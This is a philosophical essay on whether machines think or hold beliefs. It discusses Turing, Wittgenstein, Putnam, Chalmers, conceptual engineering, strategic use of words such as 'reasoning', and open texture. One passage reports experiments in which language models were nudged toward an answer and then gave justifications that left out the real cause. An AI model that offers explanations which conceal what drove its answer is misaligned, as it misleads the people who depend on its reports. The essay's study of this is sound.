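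The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, because Hacker would deny that ChatGPT understands the question. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT has no intentions can also reason in reverse and conclude that it never answers anyone. Cappelen and Dever know this and spend much of the book defending the observations, including against the suggestion that people who say such things are speaking loosely or pretending. They also point out, fairly, that we have always known that our friends understand questions, and that we learned this without a theory of mind or examining their neurons.

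But that point moves Cappelen and Dever away from Putnam, who allowed that everyone in 1750 might have been wrong to call the liquid in a flask water. If we can usually tell whether a thing understands just by talking to it, then understanding isn't hidden in the way the composition of water was. In that case, Cappelen and Dever are appealing to much the same evidence as Bennett and Hacker, who also told us to look at what a thing says and does, but the two pairs disagree about what that evidence shows.

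### If "belief" names no single kind

Putnam's account works well for water because the samples turned out to be alike. But he also discusses jade, which nineteenth-century chemists found to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People went on calling both jade, and jewellers still sell both under that name.

"Thinking" could easily be another such word. People use it of someone doing a sum, someone daydreaming and someone who has held the same opinion for years, and these may have no single thing in common. Even "dreaming" is less clearly defined than the dispute between Malcolm and Putnam suggests. As Sutton reports, the psychologist David Foulkes describes it as awareness of being in an imagined world where things happen. The sleep scientist Allan Hobson includes vivid imagery, strong emotion and bizarre events in his definition. A calm, realistic dream about filling in a form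 fits Foulkes's description much better than Hobson's.

It is hard to know how much to count as belief. People usually feel some discomfort when they meet evidence against what they believe. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that some theories treat this discomfort as part of belief, while on a loose account like Dennett's even a chess computer has beliefs. Suppose the March file turns up and the agent drops its view that the file was missing, but feels no discomfort. On the stricter theories it never believed that the file was missing, while on the looser ones it did. Both sorts of theory may describe a real kind of state, with the looser kind including more cases.

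A defender of the facts-first view can reply that a word may cover several kinds and still be useful. Psychologists now distinguish memory for events from memory for skills, which can survive when memory for events is lost. They ask more exact questions about memory rather than concluding that nobody remembers anything. "Can machines think?" might similarly be replaced by a dozen questions about particular abilities, each with an answer that doesn't depend on how people talk. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we might even have to abandon the ordinary concept of belief if no suitable kind were found.

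Another reply is that whether something is a belief may depend on what it does, not what it is made of. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches have no inner nature in common, but all are clocks. On this view, a machine's material would not prevent it from having beliefs. But someone must still say which of the many things beliefs do in human life are required, which raises the problem of the uncomfortable believer again.

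Grzankowski and colleagues' comparison with plants suggests choosing the kind that best fits how people use the word. This is sensible, but it makes usage part of what settles the matter. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes over these systems to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which more facts about the systems may not resolve. Two engineers could know everything about how the agent searched for the March file, including which state led it to the backup and how that state differs from anything in a human head, and still disagree about whether to call the state a belief.

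## The view that we must choose which concepts to use

On the decision view, the two engineers who know everything about the agent and still disagree about the word "belief" have nothing left to discover. They have to choose how to use the word from now on, and their choice can be wise or foolish, but not true or false. A town setting a speed limit makes a similar choice. Facts about accidents and braking distances can help it choose well, but they don't reveal a limit that already exists.

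### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asks "Can machines think?" but within a page replaces the question with another that he describes as closely related and much less ambiguous. He considers it dangerous to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll, and he later calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

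Turing's new question is about a party game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. He wants to know whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

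Turing considered it an advantage that typed messages hide the contestants' bodies and voices. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample contestant declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, takes about thirty seconds to add two numbers and gets the total wrong by 100, then solves a chess problem by finding checkmate.

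A good replacement question has to be easier to answer than the original, and its answer has to matter to the people who asked the original. Turing's question is easier, since anyone with a suitable machine can play the game and count the mistakes. He supports its relevance by comparing the game with an oral examination. An examiner asks a poet whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The poet replies, "It wouldn't scan." The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers already use such conversations to tell whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. So although Turing refuses to take a definition from usage, his game relies on one of the ordinary criteria for understanding.

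Turing wrote this dialogue in reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that if the only proof of thinking were to feel oneself think, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. He said that people avoid arguing about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to accept his test rather than doubt that other people think.

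Turing also raised an objection to his own game, that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. Failing the game would therefore show little about whether a machine can think, though success would count in its favour. Turing conceded that he could not abandon the old question altogether, because "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution".

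Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's imitation game, but people still argue about whether the models think. Livengood and Sytsma explain that passing might persuade few people because someone who finds the idea of a thinking machine nonsensical will conclude either that no machine could pass or that passing isn't enough. They cite the sympathy many people have felt for Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers written Chinese questions perfectly by following rules for shuffling the characters. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise give perfect answers and understand nothing. Livengood and Sytsma add that nobody can judge how close Turing's question about the game is to the question of whether machines can think without first finding out what people mean by "machine" and "think", the inquiry Turing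 hoped to avoid.

Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, interprets the game as conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts for a purpose. On Miłkowski's reading, Turing was trying to change the concept of thinking, not merely avoid it, by partly replacing it with a sharper concept of intelligence. He did so without a definition, which he explicitly said he did not want to give. The game instead works as what Dennett calls an intuition pump, a thought experiment that leads people towards a certain judgement. Readers who can imagine a machine doing well in the game have already begun to find machine thinking conceivable, even if nobody ever builds the machine. But Searle's example is also an intuition pump, and it leads many readers to the opposite judgement.

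### The seventeen-sided polygon

Turing had already argued with Wittgenstein about what people do when they extend a word. In 1939 he attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, where Wittgenstein said that mathematicians invent rather than discover. Livengood and Sytsma recount an exchange there about geometry. The ancient Greeks could draw a regular pentagon with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Nobody knew that the same tools could produce a regular polygon with seventeen sides until Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it in 1796. It seems natural to say that Gauss discovered a construction analogous to the one for the pentagon.

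Wittgenstein thought that "analogous" had two uses here. A teacher may write 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask a pupil to do something analogous starting with 102. The pupil then applies training he has already had. But a teacher who says "The analogous thing to write down next is 104" is giving the training. Wittgenstein compared the person who first constructed the seventeen-sided figure to the teacher who gives the training. Earlier geometers had no rule for what would count as doing the same for seventeen sides as for five, so that person had to supply one.

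Turing objected that it couldn't be a matter of inventing a meaning, since "we all know what 'analogous' means". Wittgenstein agreed that it was not merely that. If it were, he said, we could settle the problem much more easily by making "analogous" mean "cushion". He held that the construction does give the word a new meaning, but that "one is responsible to certain things". People with a certain training, he said, must find the new meaning useful. He then asked what someone would have found if they had come across the whole construction already written out and been the first to see its importance. Turing answered that such a person "sees the analogy with the construction of the pentagon". Turing never accepted that it was simply a matter of giving words new meanings.

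In geometry, this responsibility leaves very little room for choice. From a given length, ruler and compasses can produce only the lengths that can be calculated from it by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. The measurements of the regular seventeen-sided polygon can all be calculated this way, but those of the regular seven-sided polygon cannot, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837. Geometers could have called some rough seven-sided sketch an analogous construction, but its sides or angles would have been unequal, and they wanted a regular polygon. Even if they adopted a new rule, as Wittgenstein can say, Turing can reply that almost everything about it was already fixed.

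The exchange suggests that extending "think" to machines would not be arbitrary either. A government that decreed that toasters think would only be giving the word an unrelated meaning, as if it had made "think" mean "cushion". Wittgenstein's account implies that a worthwhile extension would have to suit people who had learned the word from one another and were used to asking a thinker for reasons and correcting its mistakes. Turing's account would instead require someone to notice an existing likeness between machines and thinkers.

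Geometers agree about what a regular polygon is, but people want different things from the word "think". An accountant who cares only whether an agent will find the March figures might accept an extension of the word that would be useless to a judge deciding whom to blame for losing them. So even if Wittgenstein and Turing had agreed about polygons, people could be responsible to all the right things and still have several reasonable extensions of "think" to choose from. Turing seems to have recognised that "think" differs from "analogous" in this way. He told Wittgenstein that everybody knew what "analogous" meant, but eleven years later he made no such claim about "think".

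### Putnam's robots

Putnam argued in 1975 that the hidden nature of water settles what the word "water" applies to. In "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964), he had taken a very different view of the word "conscious". He imagined a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being. Oscar obeys the same psychological laws as we do, which requires more than behaving like us. The best psychological theory of human beings, including what it says about beliefs, preferences and sensations, is therefore also the best psychological theory of Oscar, even if he is built of entirely different materials. Putnam also assumed that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything that people and Oscar do. He then asked whether Oscar is conscious.

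Putnam first rejected several arguments that the robot Oscar is not conscious. One is that a robot's jokes really belong to its programmer, as the music on a record belongs to the musicians. Putnam replied that Oscar might start out as helpless as a baby, grow up among people and one day invent a joke his programmer had never thought of. Other arguments rely on the fact that robots are artefacts whose makers determined their behaviour in advance. Putnam answered that if we learned that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen everything we say, we would not conclude that we had never been conscious.

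Putnam found the arguments in Oscar's favour no better. Some materialists say that the sensation of red is a physical state of the brain. Suppose that people are in state P₁ when something looks red to them, and that Oscar is in a different state, P₂. Oscar has the sensation if it is the state of being in either P₁ or P₂, but not if it is P₁ alone. Putnam complained that materialists had said nothing to help him choose between these two accounts.

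Putnam used a second story to argue against the idea that there may be a fact about Oscar's consciousness that nobody can ever know. His argument has the following steps.

1. Oscar and his fellow robots build robots of their own, which Putnam calls ROBOTS.
2. A robot philosopher asks whether ROBOTS have sensations. He can imagine being one, and he can imagine that they feel nothing, so he concludes that he will never know.
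3. We can see that he already has everything he needs, because he knows all about the ROBOTS' physical make-up and psychology. He is looking for a further fact only because his question is grammatical and he can picture both answers.
4. We stand to robots exactly as he stands to ROBOTS.
5. So the question whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery".

Putnam says we have to decide whether to treat robots as "fellow members of our linguistic community". Until we do, the sentence "Oscar is conscious", said of a robot named Oscar, is neither true nor false. If we accept robots as members, we can find out whether Oscar is conscious at a given moment in the same way we find out whether anyone else has fainted. The decision lets us make discoveries about Oscar without settling in advance what we will discover.

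Step 3 is the weakest. Someone who thinks that consciousness is a fact beyond physics and psychology can reply that, if the robots are conscious, the robot philosopher has asked a good question about the ROBOTS. The question looks empty to us only if we already doubt that there is anything further to know about the robots. The story may well make a reader less confident that there is a hidden fact, but it can't prove that there is none.

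Putnam recommended deciding in the robots' favour. His brief reason was that discriminating between beings because their parts are soft or hard seemed to him "as silly as" discriminating between people by skin colour. He added that his purpose had been to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them. The comparison is awkward for him because racial discrimination wrongs people who think and suffer whatever anyone decides about them. If there is no truth yet about whether the robot Oscar is conscious, it is unclear whom we would wrong by refusing him. Putnam could still say that it is arbitrary to treat two beings differently when they differ only in material. He also thought that the civil rights of robots might become an issue much faster than people expected, and he was right that the question would become political.

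The commentator at the same symposium thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote" and doubted that human beings have the sort of psychology that a robot could share. But he granted that people who met such a robot, talking incessantly, might "helplessly" accept it as one of themselves. He was thinking of Wittgenstein's remark that my attitude to another person is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that he has one. This is a difficulty for the decision view, because people don't decide to regard their neighbours as conscious, and they might come to regard robots as conscious without deciding to.

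The agent that looked for the March figures is not much like Oscar. It has no childhood, hunger or fatigue, and nobody has shown that the laws of human psychology apply to it. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't show that only a decision remains in the agent's case. People can still investigate how it differs from us and argue about which differences matter before they reach the point where, according to Putnam, the facts can't settle the question.

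### Generalized attitudes and new words

Some recent proposals leave consciousness aside and revise the words for other mental states. Researchers who study the inner workings of a language model can sometimes tell which concepts are active in it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, points out that this is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents a war, people need to know whether it takes the war to have happened or aims to bring it about. They need to know its propositional attitudes, attitudes such as belief and desire towards something that can be true or false. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system.

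Calling these attitudes beliefs and desires invites a dispute about whether machines have minds, so Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. He calls the work of refining them conceptual engineering. A thermostat may have no beliefs, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings would also qualify, although it is not structured like a sentence. Chalmers sets aside the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs, without dismissing it. He suspects that "belief" names several different notions, so disputes over which of them is really belief will be at least partly verbal. The two engineers could be having such a dispute, in which case both could be right about the agent.

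Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly describes these models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, suggests that such substitutes may meet objections in practice. A speaker offers to replace "beliefs" with "probability distribution", then "belief-like representation", and finally "risk representations". The audience objects each time, with one person responding to the last proposal, "Risk! Models don't feel things!"

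Congdon (2025) makes a more serious objection in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. The early chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but Congdon feels that a language model differs from it in kind, not just in degree. He thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. Whether this is urgent depends on what one wants to know. An engineer trying to prevent a disaster can stop a system that quasi-desires a war without asking whether it really wants one. But a user who wonders whether deleting an agent would harm it can't find out from the fact that it quasi-desires to continue.

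In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for entirely new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text expressed approval or disapproval, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", to remind researchers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways not yet discovered. They think that using an old word encourages researchers to see the human features they hoped to find.

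They also tried the idea on a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and taught it their meanings using examples of better and worse responses, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. People could then use the words in ordinary requests. One word controlled the length of the model's responses and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response, so that researchers could learn what that standard was.

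Hewitt and colleagues agree that we may be able to describe any new concept with existing words, but say that we still need new ones because the descriptions would often be too long to use. Without the word "house", they point out, we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we could not form words such as "houseboat". Their argument is convincing where a machine has a concept that people lack. It helps less with the question of whether machines think, because a researcher who gives a machine's state a new name has not said whether that state is a belief.

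### The charge of changing the subject

Critics of all these proposals can say that the reviser answers a question nobody asked. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and temperature was one of his examples. People judge by touch that a metal railing is colder than the wooden bench beside it, though a thermometer may show that the two have the same temperature. Carnap required the new concept to be exact, simple, useful in science and similar to the old one, though not so similar that it kept all the old judgements.

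Strawson objected in 1963 that such replacements are useless to someone puzzled by the old concept. A man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart doesn't want a physiology textbook. Similarly, someone who asks whether machines think may want to know whether there is anyone there to talk to, and a score in the imitation game won't satisfy them. Livengood and Sytsma make the same point on Wittgenstein's behalf, arguing that moving on to a better question doesn't explain why the old one seemed nonsensical.

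Conceptual engineers reply that a topic is broader than a concept, so people can change a concept and keep to the same topic. Miłkowski reports this defence and thinks that Turing believed he had kept to the topic of machine thinking. For example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excludes Pluto, but people who had learned the old list of nine planets did not think astronomers had started talking about something else. One explanation is that astronomers still used the word for the same purpose, to sort the large bodies that orbit the sun, and meant the new definition to help them do that better. Livengood and Sytsma also allow that someone who uses a term for a purpose can use it wrongly by failing to serve that purpose.

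This is a good reply where a word has one main purpose, but "think" has many. When the user says that the agent thinks the March file is missing, she explains why it opened the backup and predicts that it will stop searching if the file turns up. Chalmers's generalized attitudes serve these purposes well. But when a nurse says that a paralysed patient can still think, she is also telling the family to talk to him rather than as if he weren't there. Saying that he has generalized attitudes would not tell them this, since even a thermostat has them. Revising "think" to mean having generalized attitudes can therefore keep the subject the same for the user but change it for the nurse. We need separate tests for whether the concept itself survives such a revision, because people can use a new concept for an old purpose.

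### Using both meanings at once

A reviser who openly announces a new meaning at least tells people what to expect. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that AI researchers and companies are often less open. A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings, which is usually harmless. They call polysemy strategic when people benefit from leaving more than one meaning in play. They coin the word "glosslighting" for giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition, letting the public hear the familiar meaning, and retreating to the definition when somebody objects.

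One of their examples is "chain of thought". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. They defined a chain of thought as a series of such steps in ordinary language and explicitly left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". But they titled their paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". Developers then took up the vocabulary. In technical reports on prominent models, they credited chains of thought with improving "reasoning capabilities", and some software now has a "thinking" setting that makes the model write longer responses. A reader naturally concludes that the machine is thinking. If a critic protests, the developer can say that "thinking" refers only to the extra text.

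LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic because its effects are foreseeable and because it brings researchers attention, funding and publications. For the same reasons, they say that quotation marks and footnotes do not excuse it. They don't claim that Wei or anyone else set out to deceive people. They also distinguish the practice from Carnap's explication, in which the new meaning is supposed to replace the old one. In the practice they criticize, both meanings stay in use, and speakers rely on whichever suits them. Bennett and Hacker made much the same complaint about Young's claim that brains contain knowledge.

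Evidence about chains of thought gives the complaint some substance. When a person thinks aloud, listeners expect to learn something about how she reached her answer. Chalmers notes that the text a model writes is often a poor guide to this. He cites experiments from 2023 in which Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, for example by showing them sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models often followed the pattern and then justified their choice without mentioning it. Someone who took "thought" in its everyday sense would have trusted these explanations too much. (People also misreport their own reasons, so the difference may be one of degree.)

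Chalmers himself is open to criticism by this standard. He introduces generalized attitudes so that researchers don't have to say that machines have minds, but then calls the project of recording them "thought logging". A reader who sees only the name will not guess that the log might include a thermostat's generalized attitudes.

LaCroix and colleagues are less persuasive when they assume that the familiar meanings do not apply to AI. They write that artificial intelligence, as companies advertise it, does not exist. Cappelen and Dever would say that ChatGPT has beliefs and plans in the ordinary sense. If they are right, developers do not mislead anyone by using the ordinary words. Even "thought" is not wholly misleading as a name for the intermediate text, since models solve more problems when they write it, much as people do better at long division on paper.

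In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott offered a fairer test, which LaCroix and colleagues quote with approval. Programmers of the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, and McDermott thought these "wishful mnemonics" misled the programmers most of all. He advised them to use a name like G0034 instead and then see whether they could convince themselves or anyone else that G0034 carried out some part of understanding, a test they might pass.

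## Does a new use of "think" extend the old concept or replace it?

Suppose that by 2050 newspapers routinely report what machines think, and nobody objects. Hacker's defenders can say that this doesn't prove him wrong, because "think" may have gained a new meaning, as "mouse" did. In 1950 a zoologist could truly say that every mouse is warm-blooded, and what the zoologist meant was still true after engineers gave the name "mouse" to a plastic device with buttons. Hacker's defenders can put this argument as a dilemma for anyone who relies on changes in usage.

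1. When people say in 2050 that machines think, "think" has either the sense it has today or a new sense.
2. If it has a new sense, their statement doesn't contradict today's denial, just as plastic mice don't contradict the zoologist.
3. If it has today's sense, they are following today's rules, so today's rules already allowed people to say it of such machines.
4. In that case the rules haven't changed, and anyone who said in 2026 that they excluded all machines was wrong about them.
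5. So a change in the rules never overturns a denial that was correct when someone made it.

The dilemma defends Hacker's position only if "think" acquires a new sense. If the word keeps its sense, his position fails, though not because of any change in the word. Critics can also dispute the assumption in step 1 that there is a sharp line between keeping a sense and changing it, and the assumption in step 3 that rules decide every case in advance.

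### Why a verdict about machines can change

Suppose the phrase "thinks that the file is missing" has exactly five criteria. Someone who thinks this says that the file is missing, stops saying it when the file turns up, looks for the file in sensible places, can give reasons, and is surprised to find it in a folder already searched. Real speakers have no such list and don't count criteria. An office program from 1995 that displays the message "File missing" and removes it when the file comes back meets the first two. The agent that searched for the March figures meets the first four but never shows surprise.

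Suppose the phrase "thinks that the file is missing" applies to anything that meets at least four of the five criteria. It then applies to the 2026 agent but not to the 1995 program, and only the machines have changed. Suppose instead that the rule requires all five. Neither machine passes. If people later drop the criterion about surprise and require only the other four, the agent passes without any change to its code. Finally, suppose a software company persuades everyone to use the phrase for any program that displays a message saying the file is missing. The company has given the phrase a new meaning, and even the 1995 program now passes.

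| Rule in force | Program from 1995 (meets two) | Agent from 2026 (meets four) |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of the five criteria | No | Yes |
| All five criteria | No | No |
| The four that remain after people drop surprise | No | Yes |
| Displays a message that the file is missing | Yes | Yes |

One way to test whether people's rule for using "think" has changed is to ask them again about an old, unaltered machine. If they now say that the 1995 error message was a thought, their rule has changed. If they say that agents think but still deny that the error message was a thought, they may be applying the same rule as before.

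Wittgenstein's phrase "resembles (behaves like)" in §281 of the *Investigations* allows the answer to whether a machine thinks to change because the machine has changed. Similarly, a child who is too short for a fairground ride this summer may be allowed on next summer under the same height rule. Today's rules would then have allowed the later application of "think" all along, as step 3 of the dilemma requires. But someone who said in 1995 that the office program didn't think was still right, because she was talking about a different machine. Only the claim that no machine could ever think turns out to be false.

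Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that Hacker's account can accommodate robots that behave much as people do, but objects that it makes human behaviour the only criterion for thinking. His counterexample is that we say Rodin's bronze *Thinker* is deep in thought, although it doesn't behave at all. This is weak, because if asked, people would say that the statue only depicts a man thinking. He has a better objection to Hacker's description of grammar as a set of rules that determine meaning, which is that we can describe much of language with rules without supposing that they fixed every use beforehand.

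A word gets a new sense when speakers reassign it, but not when only the machine changes. Dropping a criterion for using the word can either preserve the old concept or replace it. When officials retired the metre bar, they replaced the standard, but lengths stayed the same as nearly as anyone could measure. When speakers stopped requiring a husband to have a wife, everyone they had called a husband still counted as one, and men married to men now counted too. If chess players let bishops move between light and dark squares, they would have to give up much of what they know about bishops, such as that a player's two original bishops can never defend each other. It is natural to say that people still have the old concepts of a metre and a husband, but that the chess players would have a new piece. Adding machines to the things that think would leave every judgement about people and dogs in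 place, as with "husband". But it would also end some inferences, such as the one from "it thinks" to "it is alive".

### Cases the rules never covered

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who worked closely with Wittgenstein around 1930, gave a reason to doubt that the rules for using a word decide every case. In "Verifiability" (1945) he imagined going next door to check that there is a cat there. He sees it, strokes it and makes it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Waismann thought that nothing in the use of "cat" settles whether he has found a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, since nobody had needed a rule for it. He concluded that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions" (quoted in Shapiro and Roberts, *Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019), and he called this feature open texture.

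Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because some shades lie between pink and red, and a paint manufacturer can remove the doubt by drawing a line. "Gold" has a definition that seems exact, but Waismann asked what we would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and emitted a new sort of radiation. We could add a rule for that substance, but we can't write rules in advance for surprises we haven't thought of. (His other examples, as Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, recounts, include a friend who disappears.)

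Simon Blackburn, in his dictionary of philosophy, illustrates open texture with "mother". For most of history the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, and usually raised it. Doctors can now transfer one woman's egg to another woman's womb, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts write that speakers in such a situation can decide the case, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". In 1990 the British Parliament decided the case, at least for legal purposes, by making the woman who carries the child the mother, whoever supplied the egg.

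Parliament's decision is a counterexample to step 3. No rule in 1890 determined whether a woman who gives birth from a donated egg is the child's mother, because nobody had thought about donated eggs. Yet it would be strange to say that Parliament gave "mother" a new sense, as engineers did with "mouse". A word can therefore keep its sense while people extend it to cases that its rules neither included nor excluded.

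Hacker can reply that the rules for "think" already covered machines, since Wittgenstein's students knew about machines and felt that it was nonsense to say that one thinks. But those machines liquefied gases and printed newspapers. Shapiro and Roberts observe that ordinary use often presupposes that certain features go together, and that open texture shows up when something has some of those features without the rest. In 1934 everything that could answer an unexpected question was also alive and had grown up among other speakers. Nobody had to decide which of these features mattered, so we can't infer from the students' reaction what their rule was for something that had only one of them.

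Shapiro and Roberts reserve the term "open texture" for cases that neither the established use of a word nor the facts can settle, so not every doubt about a machine qualifies. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea back to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. A user who can't say whether the agent thinks the file is missing may just not know how the agent works. Someone who holds the facts-first view will add that we don't yet know enough about agents, or about thinking, to conclude that the rules for using "think" don't settle the case.

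Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance provides another way for a concept to grow. He points out that no single feature makes board games, ball games and the games children play alone all games. They resemble one another as members of a family do, some in build and others in eye colour. He says that we extend the concept of number as we spin a thread, by twisting fibre on fibre, and that the thread's strength doesn't depend on any one fibre running its whole length. So pupils who learn that 4 − 7 has an answer can reasonably say that they know more about subtraction than before.

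How much the members of a family must have in common depends on how many features membership requires. If a concept applies to whatever has at least *k* of *n* listed features, any two things it applies to must share at least 2*k* − *n* of them. If four of five features are required, any two members share at least three. With only two of five required, the formula gives a negative number, so two members may share none of the listed features.

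Resemblances are easy to find. A sponge absorbs water much as a pupil absorbs a lesson, but nobody concludes from this that sponges learn. In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor distinguishes qualitative analogies, such as the model of the atom as a miniature solar system, from quantitative ones. The solar system analogy helped physicists, but they didn't conclude that electrons are planets. Family resemblance therefore explains how "think" could come to include machines, but doesn't show that it has.

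Waismann also rejected step 1 of the dilemma. He asked whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people first found ways to measure time. He thought the question had no answer, because no precise rules govern "time", and to ask whether its meaning has changed is "to operate with too blurred an expression". Shapiro and Roberts add, following Grice and Strawson, that a blurred distinction is still a distinction. Calling a plastic device a "mouse" clearly changed the word's meaning, whereas discovering a new species of mouse clearly doesn't. If "think" comes to be more like "time" than like "mouse", people in 2050 may know everything about how the word changed and still have no good answer as to whether it is the same concept.

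### When later speakers settle what earlier ones meant

The philosopher Henry Jackman argues that what people say in the future can help to determine what a word means now. If he is right, usage in 2050 could bear directly on today's denial that machines can think. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, imagines islanders who have a word "ave". On their island all birds fly and nothing else does, so they believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Then aeroplanes arrive. If the islanders first see planes in the air, they call them aves, and when one lands they conclude that some aves aren't alive. If they first see planes on the ground, they say that these aren't aves, and when one takes off they conclude that other things can fly. Either way, they think they have found out that one of their old beliefs was false, not that they have changed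 what "ave" means.

The parallel with "think" is close. Until recently, people could believe both that only thinkers can answer unexpected questions and that all thinkers are alive. If a machine answers such questions, they have to give up one of these beliefs. Someone who first meets computers as talking companions may give up the belief that all thinkers are alive, while someone who first used them as calculators may decide that answering unexpected questions doesn't require thinking. Each will feel that "think" always had the meaning they now give it.

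Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, gives the example of gold and platinum. Platinum passed the standard tests for gold until chemists learned to tell the two metals apart in the eighteenth century. When large deposits of platinum turned up in South Africa in the 1920s, people classified them as platinum. If this platinum had come into circulation before modern chemistry, people might have counted both metals as kinds of gold, and would then have taken seventeenth-century speakers to have meant both. Jackman prefers to say that "gold" meant only gold all along, partly because of what later speakers did, rather than that it was indeterminate in the seventeenth century and has become more exact since.

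Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Jackman reports that Keith Donnellan and Gary Ebbs consider views of this sort "outrageously bizarre". Jackman denies that the future would have to cause anything in the past. Somebody who said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected was right because of how people voted in 1996, but their votes didn't change the earlier remark. Unlike that speaker, however, Hacker did not mean his remarks about computers to be about the future.

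Even on Jackman's view, later speakers can't make a word have meant just anything. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, he limits the claim to changes that people make because they have learned something, and excludes those they make for practical reasons. If people come to say that machines think, he can say that they are clarifying what we mean today only if they say it because they have learned more about machines and thinking, and not because the phrase is short and sells software. Readers who reject his view can still accept that "gold" was indeterminate. By the same reasoning, "machines cannot think" may be neither true nor false today of machines that fit some of our old beliefs about thinking but not others, which is a problem for anyone who presents the sentence as a rule.

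### Three tests for a new sense

One way to tell whether a word already has a new sense is to check whether the usual inferences still hold. *Explaining How the Mind Works* (Trigg and Kalish, 2011) applies this test to "map". Neuroscientists say that the brain contains maps, meaning roughly that neighbouring points on the skin or the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the brain. It doesn't follow that the brain's owner consults or misreads these maps, so the word has a technical sense here. Trigg and Kalish see no harm in this unless someone forgets the difference and draws the old inferences.

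Another test is whether one sentence can cover both uses without making a pun. Dickens wrote that Miss Bolo went home "in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair", which is funny because "in" has a different meaning with each noun. "There are two mice on the desk, one dead and one wireless" has the same effect. The test isn't perfect, since "The book is heavy and badly argued" doesn't sound like a joke, even though "book" refers to both a physical copy and a text.

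How a speaker responds to questions also helps show whether she means a remark literally. Someone who says that the printer hates her will take it back if a colleague asks what she did to offend it, but someone who says that the dog hates the postman will not take it back if asked what the postman did. People also sometimes withdraw remarks to avoid an argument, or stand by confused ones, so this test is most reliable when it agrees with the other two.

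### Computer, memory, hallucinate

The earliest example of "computer" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from 1613, refers to a person who reckons. Observatories and laboratories later employed many human computers. The dictionary's first example of the word for a machine, from 1897, describes a device like a circular slide rule. When Turing wrote in 1936 about what "the computer" does at each step of a calculation, he meant a man with a pencil and paper. By 1950 he was writing "human computer" to prevent misunderstanding.

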